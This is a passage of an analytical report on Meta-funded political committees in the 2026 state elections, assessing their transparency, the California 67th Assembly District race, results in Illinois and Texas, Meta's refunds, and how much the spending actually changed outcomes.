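The word "astroturfing" mostly does not fit Meta's committees. A committee makes little effort to look like a popular movement when it reports its single donor and that donor announces it to the press. The committees did not launch with a list of member organizations or a panel of retired senators. An unfamiliar name on an advertisement may leave viewers unaware of the sponsor, but it doesn't by itself persuade them that thousands of people share the message.

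Critics have a better argument about Meta's two partisan committees. American Edge presented Republicans and Democrats together to suggest that both parties agreed. With the partisan committees, each party's voters instead hear from a group that backs only their side, though Meta funds both. A Democratic primary voter could reasonably assume that Making Our Tomorrow is a group of fellow Democrats. Whether that amounts to astroturfing depends on how its advertisements present the group, since a bland name alone is weak evidence of an attempt to fake popular support.

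## What voters were told and what the money achieved in 2026

### California's 67th Assembly District

Some of Meta's money went to help Mark Pulido, a Democrat, in one of California's most expensive legislative races of 2026. It came through California Leads, a super PAC funded mainly by Meta and Google, rather than through Meta's own California committee. Pulido was running in the 67th Assembly District, which stretches from Cerritos, in Los Angeles County, to parts of Anaheim and Fullerton in Orange County. The district's Democratic member had reached her term limit. California puts all the candidates for a seat on one primary ballot, and the top two advance to the November election regardless of party.

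Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker, looked like the strongest Democrat in April. The state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed her. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that her campaign's polling put her solidly ahead of Pulido, a Cerritos city councilmember. Outside groups spent $9.2 million promoting him and attacking her between April 9 and the June 2 primary.

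The table lists the main outside spenders as of May 29, as tallied by Hews (2026) in the Los Cerritos Community News, a local newspaper.

| Spender | Main funders | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grow California | Crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, investor Tim Draper | Over $3.2 million | For Pulido, against Briceño |
| California Leads | Google, Meta | About $1.26 million | For Pulido |
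| Airbnb's committee | Airbnb | Nearly $1 million | Mostly for Pulido |
| Hotel industry committees | California Hotel and Lodging Association | Nearly $900,000 | For Pulido, against Briceño |
| Advance California | Apartment owners, life sciences companies | Over $700,000 | Against Briceño |
| JOBSPAC | California Chamber of Commerce | Over $325,000 | Against Briceño |
| Uber's committee | Uber | Over $264,000 | Mostly against Briceño |
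| Two casino committees | Local casinos | About $548,000 | For Briceño |
| Unite Here Local 11 | The union Briceño helps lead | Over $200,000 | For Briceño |

California Leads accounted for about a seventh of the total. Meta had provided $5 million of the group's initial funding of about $10 million, so perhaps $600,000 of the spending on Pulido came from Meta.

Paulo Morales, a Republican, came first in June with 31.8% of the vote. Pulido led Briceño for second place by 2,292 votes, 25.9% to 23.3%, in the June 9 count on the California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 67* (2026). Pulido then beat Morales in November with 62.8% of the vote in incomplete returns, according to Asian Journal's *Mark Pulido wins Assembly seat spanning Los Angeles and Orange counties* (2026).

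The November result is almost no evidence of what the money achieved. The four Democrats in the primary together won 62% of the vote, nearly the same share Pulido won in November. Briceño would very likely have beaten Morales too, so the spending could only have mattered in the June primary.

Briceño told Wolffe that the money was "absolutely" the reason Pulido got through the primary. She may well be right, since she would have finished ahead of him if about 1,150 of his voters had chosen her instead. But Pulido had also served three terms on a school board and been mayor of Cerritos twice. Briceño shared the rest of the Democratic vote with two other candidates, one of whom had the outgoing member's endorsement.

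If money decided the primary, California Leads' spending probably wasn't the decisive part. When Voice of OC covered the race earlier in the spring, California Leads had already reported spending over $1.2 million, and Briceño said polls still had her in the lead. California Leads had added very little by May 29, while Grow California's reported total roughly doubled and spending against Briceño rose from about $952,000 to nearly $3 million. This evidence is only suggestive, because the polls she cited may have been taken before most of the advertisements ran.

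### Who runs California Leads

Political operatives including Nathan Click, a longtime adviser to Governor Gavin Newsom, run California Leads. According to *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’*, a Politico article from early 2026, the group's first $10 million or more came from Meta, Google and the venture capital firm of Ron Conway, who also backed Leading the Future. California Leads said these companies would not pick its candidates or shape its strategy.

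Nothing on the public record contradicts this. But Meta and Google knew what kind of committee they were funding, and Click's team could guess without instructions which candidates the companies would dislike. Unhappy donors could also stop giving. Still, this arrangement does differ from the California committee, which Meta's own executives run.

Meta's $5 million donation to California Leads very probably did not come out of the California committee's $20 million. Politico lists Meta itself as the donor and treats Meta's two committees as separate efforts. CalMatters' total for Meta's California spending in 2025, nearly $30 million, also suggests this, because it is about the sum of the $20 million, the $4.6 million in lobbying and a separate $5 million. But California Leads went on to spend $17 million by November, and some of the later money could have come from Meta's committee.

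### What the advertisements said

*The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*, which Firstenberg wrote for the Phoenix Project, a group that criticizes tech money in politics, examines California Leads and Grow California. He found that both PACs promoted local politicians whom voters already knew and carefully avoided mentioning the tech industry, especially AI. California Leads' advertisements for Andrae Gonzales, a Bakersfield city councilman running for the Assembly, showed a union electrician and other working-class people explaining why they supported him. Firstenberg describes similar advertisements for Pulido, but Grow California paid for those, so they aren't evidence about Meta's money.

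The finding also holds for Forge the Future Project, one of Meta's own committees, which ran digital advertisements in Texas for Kelly Hancock, a Republican candidate for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. The Hancock advertisement was about keeping taxes low and did not mention AI or data centers, according to the Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026).

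American Edge had also relied on local messengers, but they defended technology companies. Viewers of the Gonzales or Hancock advertisements could not have told from the message that technology was involved.

Firstenberg goes further and writes that the tech-backed committees "obfuscated their connection to the tech industry." California law makes that connection hard to hide completely. A committee that pays for a political ad there must name itself and its three largest contributors of $50,000 or more in the ad. Any California Leads ad that followed the law should therefore have named both Google and Meta. Many viewers will miss a few lines of text at the end of a television ad, but American Edge's viewers got no such disclosure.

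The same rule weakens the charge of dark money. Advocate Magazine, a publication for trial lawyers, calls California Leads and Grow California "deceptive dark money" but also names the funders of each. Its complaint about the groups' names is fairer, since the name "California Leads" gives no hint that Google and Meta were funding it.

Texas Scorecard found that Meta's Republican committee filed its Texas campaign finance reports as "Forge the Future Project with Meta." The name it gave the IRS omits "with Meta." Texans who saw the longer name on an advertisement would have known that Meta was the sponsor.

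One reply to Firstenberg is that campaigns usually run on what voters care about, and very few people choose a state legislator over AI disclosure rules. Gonzales had built his own campaign around housing, education and the cost of living, so California Leads did not invent a platform for him. Other AI-funded groups campaign the same way. Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, as a "Trump conservative" and never explicitly mentioned AI, according to MyParisTexas.

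This is a good answer to the charge of trickery, but the committees had another reason to avoid the subject. AI and data centers were unpopular in 2026, and an advertisement praising a candidate as friendly to them might have lost the candidate votes. Some voters did care about the issue, and they had to find the connection in the small print.

### The rest of California

By Firstenberg's count, California Leads spent over $1.66 million on Gonzales, more than it spent on Pulido. It also spent over $820,000 on David Penaloza, a Santa Ana councilman. These sums are far above the state's cap on direct contributions, so they must have been independent spending, although Firstenberg describes them as money for "candidate coffers."

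Rivera (2026) reported in *Andrae Gonzales leads Saul Ayon in early results for Assembly District 35* that Gonzales was ahead on election night in November. Penaloza's race was much closer. His opponent, Jessie Lopez, is a labor organizer who called for regulating AI, and Grow California had spent over $1.1 million on advertisements against her. Lopez finished fewer than 1,000 votes behind in June. Elattar (2026) reported in *Lead Flips in Tight State Assembly Race* that she took the lead on November 7 for the first time since election night.

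The Fresno reprint of Wolffe's article, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*, also lists city councilmember Annalisa Perea as a winner who had help from a Meta-funded committee. That committee could be California Leads or Meta's own.

Across the state, Wolffe counted at least nine business-backed Democrats who won seats after Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million. California Leads and Grow California, which spent $24 million, accounted for 30% of all independent expenditures on legislative races. Spending on these races set a record. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) found in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that it had passed $128 million by October 29, compared with $74.2 million in 2022.

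Tech donors did far worse in the race for governor. Many of them supported Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, who received more than $13 million in direct contributions and more than $21 million in support from independent committees. He won less than 4% of the primary vote. Two days after the primary, Smith (2026) called Big Tech the clear loser in a Bloomberg column, *Tech Bet Big on California*. Firstenberg counted only the legislative candidates backed by California Leads and Grow California, and found that eleven of twelve had advanced to November. These assessments can both be true, since a million dollars goes much further in an Assembly district than in a statewide race.

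Meta's California committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor, according to Anastasakos. Becerra appears to have won, based on a November 7 Asian Journal headline about him making history in California. Meta's money is unlikely to have made the difference, since Democrats have won every election for governor there since 2010 and Mahan failed with almost thirty times as much. A company might still want to be on record as helping the person who will sign or veto the next AI bill.

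The $1.2 million for Becerra was a small part of what Meta put into the California committee. After a $3 million refund, the committee still had nearly $16 million for other candidates or later elections.

### Illinois and Texas

Meta's own committees have their clearest results in Illinois, where Making Our Tomorrow spent about $750,000 on four Democratic primaries for the state House in March 2026. Its preferred candidate won in only one of the four, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*.

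Paul Kendrick won the Democratic nomination for the 12th District, in Chicago. Adam Braun lost in the 13th and Aja Kearney in the 34th. Jaime Andrade, the incumbent in the 40th, lost to Miguel Alvelo Rivera, whose victory United Working Families celebrated in its *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026). Democratic nominees for Chicago seats rarely face a serious challenge in November, so the primary was the decisive contest for Kendrick as well.

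Kendrick had received the most early help, about $142,000 of the first $340,000 that the committee spent on advertisements, according to Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*. One race isn't enough to tell whether the extra money helped him win or the committee spent more on him because he already looked like the strongest of the four.

The three losing candidates also had other wealthy backers. A sports betting committee funded by DraftKings and FanDuel spent over $2.5 million on ten state legislative races. Its candidates won seven of them, and the three who lost were Andrade, Kearney and Braun.

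Meta's support may even have hurt Braun. The campaign of his opponent, Demi Palecek, attacked him for it and called Mark Zuckerberg a "MAGA billionaire," according to The Chicagoland Journal's *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun*. We can't tell how many votes this moved, but a rival campaign was able to find out who was behind Making Our Tomorrow and tell voters, despite the committee's bland name.

Illinois legislators were due to consider a tax on social media, limits on the algorithms that children see, and a two-year halt to data center incentives. Only the incentive halt is closely related to AI, which supports the critics' view that Meta wants friendly legislators for more than one reason.

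In Texas, Forge the Future Project spent over $1.2 million on Republican candidates before the March primary. About $495,000 went to support Hancock, and much of the rest went to candidates for the state Senate. ProPublica lists $1.36 million in total spending from January through March, so nearly all of it must have gone to Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the leaders of both chambers have made data centers a priority for the 2027 session, and Meta has a direct interest in that debate because it has data centers in the state. The reports on this spending don't include the candidates' results, so the Texas races can't be counted as wins or losses for the committee.

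Texas Scorecard found that Meta gave this committee $1.365 million in February alone, but based on the IRS filings, no more than $750,000 seems to have come directly from Meta. The Texas reports may list Meta as the source of money that first passed through the national committee.

### The refunds

Meta took back $25 million of the original $65 million before the general election, leaving $40 million. The national committee returned $22 million of its $45 million in two payments in July and August, and the California committee returned $3 million in August. The national committee had also passed about $6 million to other political groups, so it had at most $17 million for everything else.

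A Meta spokesperson told *The New York Times* that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and would not explain further, so any more specific reason for them is inference.

The simplest explanation is that most primaries were over by July. In a safe district the primary usually decides who will hold the seat, so Meta may have had few races left to influence.

Public opinion may be another reason. Sledge found that the federal AI super PACs cut their spending sharply after the primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the industry had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and feared for their jobs. Meta could have reached the same conclusion, especially after Illinois.

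Meta may also have decided that it was better to spend through California Leads than through its own committees. California Leads had spent $8.8 million by the end of June and roughly twice that by November. No evidence connects the refunds to this increase, and Google or other donors could have paid for it. A need for cash is the least likely reason for the refunds, because Meta takes in $25 million in revenue in about an hour.

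### How much the money changed

Tech-backed candidates won most of their legislative races in California, but they were often likely to win anyway. Political analysts quoted in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* said that tech-funded super PACs mostly succeeded by backing Democrats in safe Democratic districts. Firstenberg found that California Leads and Grow California relied on detailed polling. A committee with good polls can choose candidates who are already doing well and build an excellent record even if its advertisements persuade nobody.

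A better test is a close race between two Democrats, like the June primary in the 67th District. Even there, at least seven business-funded groups spent on the same side, so it is hard to tell how much difference any one of them made. Large sums failed in similar contests. Jackie Elward, a progressive backed by unions, won an Assembly seat north of San Francisco even though a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting her Democratic opponent. Meta did not pay for that campaign.

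Meta's committees work on state races, so they are not responsible for the AI industry's federal wins or losses. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, and that the industry's biggest bet in a competitive general election race failed. Leading the Future and a rival network that favors stronger safeguards spent that money. Some coverage makes Meta's committees easy to confuse with these federal groups. IPM Newsroom's scorecard, for example, lists Making Our Tomorrow next to Leading the Future's Democratic arm under the heading of artificial intelligence.

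The money may have affected people who weren't its targets. Josh Lowenthal, an Assembly Democrat who has written bills to regulate social media, said in early 2026 that the new spending scared him. He predicted that within three years it would change the makeup of the legislature for a generation. His fear is evidence for the chilling effect that critics describe, but it didn't stop him from speaking out. He made the remarks at an event for children's safety advocates, where he was trying to raise the alarm.

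Meta ultimately wants to influence votes on bills, and that effect cannot be measured yet. California's new legislators take their seats on December 7, 2026. The advertisements that helped elect Pulido were not about his positions on AI, and he could turn out to be less friendly to Meta than California Leads hoped.
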